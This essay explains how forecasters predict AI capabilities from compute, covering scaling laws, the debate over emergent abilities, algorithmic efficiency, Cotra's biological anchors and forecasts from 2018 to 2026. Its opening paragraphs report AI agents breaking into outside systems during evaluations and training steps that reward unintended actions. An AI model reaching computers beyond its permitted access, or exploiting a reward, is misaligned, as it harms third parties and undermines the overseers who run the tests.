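R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. Later training lets models use such tools. The model writes a command, another program runs it and adds the result to the context, and this repeats until the task ends. A check then scores the outcome, for example by testing whether software the model was asked to repair now works. One reward may therefore apply to a long series of actions, including steps that nobody intended to encourage.

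Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that in August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Later that month, after break-ins by its own models during misconfigured tests, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In pre-training a model only predicts stored text, but in these environments it runs commands that can reach real computers, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward.

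## Whether growth in data and compute predicts what a model can do

Many forecasters use the growth in training compute to predict what future AI models will be able to do. They assume that more compute and data lower a model's loss, that a lower loss raises its benchmark scores, and that higher scores make it more useful. The evidence is strongest for the link between compute and loss. Better algorithms and post-training complicate these forecasts, because they can make a model more capable without more pre-training compute.

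### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

GPT-4's training run was too large for OpenAI to tune its settings by trial and error. OpenAI therefore developed training methods that behave predictably at every size, and used small runs to predict the result of the large one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the form of the scaling law that the researchers fitted to the small runs:

loss = a × C^b + c

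C is training compute, a and b are fitted constants (b is negative), and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The small models used the same training method as GPT-4 and, in OpenAI's words, "at most 10,000x less compute". The researchers predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training run began, without using any partial results. They measured the loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data, and the prediction was highly accurate.

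This is good evidence that a developer can forecast loss across a very large increase in compute if the training method stays the same. Outsiders cannot check the result, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's compute, size or training data.

OpenAI also predicted a benchmark score. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The researchers found that

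average of −ln(pass rate) ≈ α × C^−k

where α and k are positive constants. As a made-up example, an average of 3.0 corresponds to a typical pass rate of 5 per cent. If k is 0.1, a thousand times as much compute halves the average to 1.5, and the typical pass rate rises to 22 per cent.

The researchers sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded predictions for each group before GPT-4's training ended. The prediction they published in detail, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. But the method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, so it cannot be used to predict when a model will first solve a problem that smaller ones never solve.

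Some trends also reverse. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet regardless of its outcome, but GPT-4 did better.

### Abilities that appear abruptly

GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition jumped from 12 to 56 per cent when the model size doubled. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. They also include techniques that help only large models. The table gives some of the scales at which they saw an ability appear:

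| Ability | Model | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | GPT-3 | 175 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | PaLM | 540 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
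| Benefiting from instruction tuning | FLAN | 68 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

The scale at which an ability appears is known only roughly, since each model family comes in only a few sizes, and it varies between families. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before it could do the same arithmetic. Instruction tuning worsened the performance of Google's models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but another team soon got it to work on smaller T5 models.

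Extrapolating from GPT-3's results on WiC would have been misleading. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, which Brown and colleagues partly blamed on its reading only from left to right. More scale turned out to be enough, since the largest version of PaLM, which also reads from left to right, did clearly better than chance.

### The metric objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L of its tokens are right. If the tokens are independent, then

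accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right (per cent) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 11 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 0.5 |

The chance of getting each token right rises by 0.15 with each row, and the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. Accuracy on whole answers stays near zero at first, then jumps from 11 to 60 per cent. A small test exaggerates this effect, because with 200 questions the model in the first row would usually get none right and appear to lack the ability completely.

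Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they scored whole answers but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

They then looked at BIG-bench, the source of many of the claimed cases. More than 92 per cent of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. They also created apparent jumps in the performance of image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

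The argument explains much of the pattern in arithmetic, but perhaps not all of it. If GPT-3 had to get three independent digits right in each two-digit sum, the chance of getting each digit right would have risen from 49 to 82 per cent between the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. That is still a large step for a doubling in size. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that the independence assumption is false.

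### Replies to the objection

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that as small models grew, their loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which have no partly correct answers, and because the improvement in loss did not predict the scale at which a score would rise.

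Later studies found jumps under smooth metrics too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and C-Eval, another set of exam questions, from checkpoints saved during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve only when pre-training loss fell below a certain value. A developer may therefore be able to predict the loss accurately without knowing in advance how low it must fall before performance on a given task improves.

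*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) adds evidence from small models that learned addition from different random starting points. When tested on longer numbers, the models split into distinct clusters of better and worse performance. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. For such a task, average performance over many runs could rise smoothly with scale even though each run either learns the skill or fails to.

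The statistics behind the objection are also open to dispute. The emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used divides the total rise in performance by the typical step between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The total rise is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which is below their threshold even though the last step is a jump of 70 points. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and some translation, on which improvement remains discontinuous under other metrics.

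Another reply is that the metric matters, but that this doesn't make future abilities predictable. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the work does not explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. People also often care about the strict metric. A program with one wrong token may not run, so it helps its author little that the other tokens are right.

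A follow-up study, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), finds that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30, it scores a point when the other three have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but not when one of them has 0.40. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale.

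The metric objection is convincing for many long answers that are scored as either entirely right or entirely wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but notes that researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations.

### Predicting scores across model families

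Researchers outside the large companies rarely have enough models of one family to fit a curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined 77 published base models from 21 families. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on standard benchmarks and looked for a few underlying measures that explain most of the differences. One general measure accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and three accounted for about 97 per cent.
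2. Within each family, they checked how these measures changed with training compute. The general measure rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but some families gained more from the same compute than others.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score on a new task from the three measures.

On such a curve, equal steps in the underlying measure might give scores of 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 per cent. A plot of only two or three models would make the rise from 12 to 88 per cent look like a sudden jump.

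For the main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP), then predicted the scores of 30 models that used more. This let them forecast performance on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. For arithmetic, they had to lower the compute limit because some models below the original limit already had nearly perfect scores.

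The method also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task, using the results of models that scored more than 10 percentage points lower. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the emergent tasks were again accurate, which makes it less likely that the formulas merely fit results that were already known.

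However, the method needs benchmark results for the model in question, or at least for smaller members of its family, because it predicts scores from other scores. A forecaster who knows only that a future model will use 100 times as much compute does not know how efficiently its developer will use that compute.

### Better algorithms

Compute alone poorly predicts what models from different years can do, mainly because developers have learned to get the same results with less of it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared how much compute image classification networks needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, because it trained for 22 times fewer epochs and each epoch took half as much arithmetic. The compute required had halved about every 16 months.

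The figure depends on the starting point. AlexNet came very close to its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and stopping it there would reduce the gain to about 30-fold. Progress was faster in translation, where the Transformer matched the 2014 Seq2Seq system three years later using 61 times less compute.

Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in training compute between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to estimate that "effective compute" had grown 7.5 million-fold. Effective compute is the compute that 2012 methods would have needed to match the later results. They thought the estimate was probably too low because it leaves out breakthroughs that made new tasks possible.

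*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. In this law, each parameter and each token counts for more every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, though the 90 per cent interval runs from about two to 22 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew roughly a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for about 58 per cent of the combined growth. Ho and colleagues warned that they saw no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

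Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual changes behind this number. They removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time and found that most saved less than half the compute each. Together with the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the changes they tested gave only a 7.9-fold gain at small scale.

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers mattered more as models grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to typical compute for notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch. Dividing compute between model size and training data according to the Chinchilla results instead of Kaplan's multiplied the gain by 3.7, and changes whose benefit does not depend on scale multiplied it by about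 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, slower growth in compute would also reduce the gains from algorithms, so a forecaster cannot treat the two as separate trends and multiply them. The measured rate of progress would also depend on which model is used as the baseline. The efficiency of a series of growing mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, improves by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers.

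The 352-fold figure is much less certain than the small-scale results. Gundlach and colleagues did not train any model with more than 29 million parameters, and a slightly different slope for LSTMs would change the extrapolation considerably. Researchers have also spent far less effort finding the best way to scale LSTMs. The study did not test improvements in training data, which might explain some of the gap between 3,360 and 22,000.

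### Equal pre-training, different results

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 have the same base model, but R1 scored about twice as high on the AIME mathematics competition. A forecast based on pre-training compute alone would have given both the same score.

The size of the effect depends on the training and the test. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 scored about the same on average before and after RLHF, so OpenAI concluded that its exam ability came mainly from pre-training. RLHF matters much more for following requests, as OpenAI had found with InstructGPT.

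Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If that is right, and compute grows fivefold a year, developers would need about 17 months to get the same gain from compute alone. Reasoning models also cost more to run, so the same model may perform differently depending on how much computation its user pays for.

Forecasters can predict the effect of some techniques once they exist. Ruan and colleagues used results from weak models to predict how much stronger ones would improve at school mathematics by writing out their reasoning, and by taking the most common of five answers. Writing out the reasoning helped more as models improved. But these forecasts require results from models that use the technique, so they could not have included reinforcement learning for reasoning before anyone had tried it.

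### From benchmark scores to useful work

Even an accurate forecast of a model's score may not predict how well it does on harder versions of the same task. GPT-4 solved 67 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval, up from 48 per cent for GPT-3.5. On LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones. Its rating on Codeforces, which runs programming contests, was below the 5th percentile. The models had clearly improved at programming, but a user with difficult problems would have noticed little change.

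*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues more generally that researchers tend to find a smooth metric only after an ability has appeared on the metric people care about, and that it is unclear whether they could have used the smooth metric to predict the ability beforehand. One of the best ways to discover new abilities is to release a model and see what people do with it.

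## 2018 to 2026: forecasts built on the trend, and how they fared

OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute started a debate about how long the growth could last and what it meant for future AI. Many later forecasts extend the same trend, often to predict when people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

### The 2018 debate about compute growth

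OpenAI thought that training compute could keep doubling every 3.4 months for "several more years". The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their chips to run trained networks, so they could move many of them to training. OpenAI expected cost and physics to end the trend eventually but gave no date.

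Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when developers would run out of money. Compute grew about tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (His inputs actually give 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings the limits below forward by less than a year.) He started from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero:

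| Who pays | Most they could spend on one run | Years until the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| A large technology company | $20 billion | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| The US government, at 1 per cent of GDP | $200 billion | 5 to 6 |
| The US government, if new chips cut prices a further 1,000-fold | $200 billion | 8 to 10 |

Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected growth to continue at this rate for five more years. Carey called that bold, since private companies would have fallen behind the trend by then.

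Growth at this rate had already stopped. GPT-3, in 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and its estimated cost of $4.6 million was far below Carey's limits. He had presented them as upper bounds and warned that the trend could end sooner.

Carey also compared the trend with the human brain. Published estimates of the compute needed to simulate a brain had a median of 10^18 operations per second, so 18 years of thinking would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days. He argued that with this much compute and a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, an AI should be able to learn what an 18-year-old can. The trend would have reached this amount by early 2022. Grok 4 came close in 2025, with about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. But the estimates for simulating a brain differ by a factor of more than 10^11, so coming close to the median is weak evidence of what a model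 can do.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same data. If compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit had produced less progress than they thought. The growth was also harder to sustain, so progress would probably slow soon, at a disappointing level. He pointed out that people usually see rapidly rising research costs as a bad sign, as in drug development.

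A 2019 reply, *On AI and Compute*, objected that this assumes we can measure AI's capability precisely. If we can't, the compute data might mean that AI was more capable than it looked. It also used a much lower estimate for the brain, 10^16 operations per second, which puts 18 years of thinking at roughly 10^25 FLOP. It predicted a training run of that size within five years, even if growth slowed. GPT-4 passed that level in March 2023, a year before the deadline. Garfinkel correctly predicted that compute growth would slow, but also expected progress to slow with it, which didn't happen.

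### Sutton's bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from the history of AI that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples include chess, where the program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Building in knowledge helps at first, he wrote, but progress then levels off, while search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

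Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave no dates or numbers, so his argument is hard to judge as a forecast. GPT-3 fits it well, and so does the Transformer, since its advantage over older networks appears to grow with compute. But Sutton credited the falling price of computation, whereas most of the growth in training compute since then has come from higher spending. InstructGPT also showed that a small amount of human guidance can make a large difference once a model has learned from a huge amount of text.

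After GPT-3, Gwern Branwen made a stronger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He argued that once researchers have a design that scales, they can train ever larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many problems. He thought DeepMind held a weaker version, in which researchers still had to invent the parts of a mind one by one before scaling them up.

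His argument starts from the loss, measured in bits per character of text. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning words and punctuation brings it to between 3 and 4. At about 2 bits, a model's sentences begin to make sense. People reach about 0.7. To close the remaining gap, a model has to get things right that depend on understanding, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt. Mistakes of this kind are rare, so they hardly affect the average. Always choosing the right pronoun for "Janelle", for instance, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

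Branwen admitted that this had never fully convinced him. Learning to reason from text might have needed more text than exists, or impossibly large models. GPT-3 persuaded him because its loss kept falling as predicted and it could learn tasks from its prompt.

He then extrapolated GPT-3's scaling law to a hypothetical GPT-4 with 1,000 times as much compute:

2.57 × 3,640^−0.048 ≈ 1.73 for GPT-3

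2.57 × 3,640,000^−0.048 ≈ 1.24 for the hypothetical model

He did not claim to know what a model with that loss could do. His comparison with GPT-2 was misleading. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss of 3.3, but that figure is in bits and GPT-3's is in natural units. In natural units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter.

The real GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, but nobody can check the number because OpenAI did not publish a comparable loss. Branwen's general expectation that models 100 to 1,000 times larger in compute would be much more capable has held up well. He wrongly thought it unlikely that many other developers would change their research plans in response, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". A note added to the essay in 2025 acknowledges that the race did, roughly, happen.

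### How Cotra's biological-anchors model works

In 2020, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Her answer, *Draft report on AI timelines*, forecasts when developers could afford to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Its model has four parts.

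**Compute needed.** Cotra used the brain as evidence that a certain amount of compute can produce general intelligence. Epoch AI's guide to the model lists six ways of estimating that amount, called "anchors". One uses the computation a brain performs as a person grows up, and another uses all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Three others assume a neural network with about the brain's processing power and use scaling laws to estimate how much training it needs. They differ in their horizon, which is roughly how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. The sixth bases the network's size on the human genome. Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90 per cent and left 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them are too low.

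**Algorithmic progress.** The amount of compute needed falls as methods improve. Her median estimates for four of the anchors were:

| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | FLOP needed by 2100 | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10^28 | 10^26 | 3.5 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 | 2 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 10^34 | 2 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^36 | 2 |

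**Price.** A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and Cotra assumed that this would double every 2.5 years.

**Spending.** The last part is how much a developer would spend on one training run. Multiplying this by the FLOP per dollar gives the compute available in each year. The probability for that year is the share of the range of compute requirements that the developer could afford.

Cotra's median forecast was about 2050, with a probability of about 15 per cent by 2036. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives 18 per cent by 2036 and shows how much her forecast depended on her assumptions. Her median was 2090 under conservative settings and 2040 under aggressive ones.

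### Her 2022 revision and the problem of data

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040. She put the probability at 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered her bar for a transformative model. She had assumed it must do nearly everything a remote worker can, but now thought automating most of AI research was enough, since faster AI progress would soon bring the other abilities. Programming also seemed learnable with short training horizons, which need less compute. She had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and some benchmarks had improved faster than forecasters expected.

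Following Kaplan and colleagues, Cotra had assumed that the data needed grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters. In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should grow in proportion to N. A model the size of the brain would then need more data and therefore more compute, which makes the forecast date later. Critics replied that a more efficient way to train could only make AI arrive sooner. Both arguments are valid, but they start from different assumptions. The new law raises the compute needed to train a network of a fixed size, but lowers the compute needed to reach a given loss.

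Another difficulty, raised by a reader of the *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, was that Cotra's median model needed 22 trillion data points, while one estimate put the public text available for training at only 3.2 trillion tokens. That estimate was much too low, since by 2025 Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens.

### Objections to the model, and what went wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. According to the wiki article *Bio Anchors*, he thought such forecasts had never worked and would always put AGI about 30 years away. He did not trust the anchors and expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that AGI would probably arrive before the 2050s because researchers would keep looking for such an approach.

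Nostalgebraist, a blogger, argued that the model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He also noticed that its rate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper, Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it treated important rates as single fixed numbers.

The model's defenders answered that its structure was more useful than its exact dates. Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog Cold Takes that some conclusions depended on few of its estimates. For example, he thought AI models would probably reach the brain's size within about a decade, and even very high compute requirements would probably become affordable this century. A reader of the *Draft report on AI timelines* compared it to a climate model, saying that someone who thought data was the main obstacle could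 enter that assumption and still use the framework.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compared Cotra's model with six years of results. It drew on John Crox's 2025 review of a later version by Tom Davidson, who had added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Crox found that Cotra and Davidson had been fairly accurate about spending and chip prices but had left out longer training runs. Above all, they had assumed that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3.0. Effective compute had therefore grown 10.7-fold a year, not the 3.6-fold they had forecast.

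The medium-horizon anchor requires about 10^11 times as much compute as GPT-3 used in 2020. In a simplified calculation, compute reaches that level by 2040 if it grows 3.6-fold a year, and in 2031 if it grows 10.7-fold a year. Crox's version of Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. She chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark, but no such benchmark exists for transformative AI. Alexander attributes the slower progress on image classification to its being an easy task, on which researchers had already made the simple improvements.

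His diagnosis is plausible but less certain than it looks. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, but their 95 per cent interval runs from about 5 to 14 months. At 14 months, algorithms improve about 1.8-fold a year, which is closer to Cotra's 1.3 than to Epoch AI's 3.0. A reader of Astral Codex Ten also noted that Cotra's own 2022 revision listed about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. The corrected date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now believe, but no event has yet confirmed it.

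Astral Codex Ten judges Yudkowsky's objection partly right. No new approach has replaced deep learning. Reasoning models sped up progress from 2024, but Alexander does not count them as the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. But Yudkowsky seems to have been right that 2050 was too late.

### Predictions that growth would stall

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues examined more than 1,000 papers and found that progress in fields such as image recognition and translation depended heavily on more compute. They concluded that continuing this way was rapidly becoming economically and environmentally unsustainable.

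Two years later, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington reached a similar view in *AI and Compute* (2022). They noted that new record-setting models often relied on larger networks and more powerful computers rather than new ideas. They concluded that OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling could continue for a few years at most, and that the slowdown might already have begun. Arithmetic supports their conclusion. If GPT-3's training cost had doubled every 3.4 months from May 2020, a single run would have cost as much as the annual output of the United States by about August 2026.

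Both papers were right that each improvement costs far more than the last. Lohn and Musser were also right that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, but this did not show how fast it would grow afterwards. It has still grown about fivefold a year since 2020, because developers were willing to spend much more than before.

### A forecasting contest on MATH and MMLU

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. He compared the first predictions with the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022):

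| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (per cent) | Actual result (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Recognising images altered to fool a network | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The MATH result came from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with extra training on mathematical text. The forecasters had not expected a score of about 50 per cent until 2025. The MMLU result came from Chinchilla. Both models were built with fairly simple, mostly known methods and a great deal of compute, so a forecaster who took scaling more seriously might have come closer. But extra compute did not help everywhere, and resistance to altered images improved more slowly than predicted. Four benchmarks over one year are also too few to show that forecasters always underestimate AI.

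### What forecasters extrapolate in 2026

Several current forecasts extend the trend in what models can do, rather than in compute alone. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scored 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and slightly faster than that between GPT-5 and Astra.

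Forecasting with the index still assumes that progress is steady enough to extrapolate, but not that it comes from larger training runs, so the index can include gains from better algorithms and reinforcement learning. But no particular score corresponds to AGI or to automating a job, so a forecaster needs further evidence to turn a score into a date.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), apart from the last two, which Anthropic gives in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026):

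| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In the January table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, and the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months. METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it cannot tell whether the trend still holds for the newest models.

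The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach a working month of about 167 hours in spring 2027. But a model at that level would still fail half of the month-long tasks. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) considered month-long tasks at 80 per cent reliability. Models would reach that level in 2029, four years later, if the horizon doubled every 170 days, or in about mid-2028 if it doubled every four months.

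The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such a system needs. Like Cotra's model, it forecasts when growing compute will meet a requirement, but it bases that requirement on the performance of existing AI rather than on the brain. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

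The Forecasting Research Institute asks people for their judgement instead of fitting a curve, so its forecasts do not require compute or benchmark trends to continue. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The definition of AGI is demanding, since AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

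These dates differ partly because the forecasts define their milestones differently. An AI could replace programmers years before it outperforms the best lawyers and accountants. Forecasters also disagree about whether success on test tasks carries over to real work, and about what happens if compute grows more slowly. Redwood Research expects AI to start speeding up AI research substantially when models can handle tasks that take about a month. It also expects growth in compute to slow around the same time, which could offset some of that gain.
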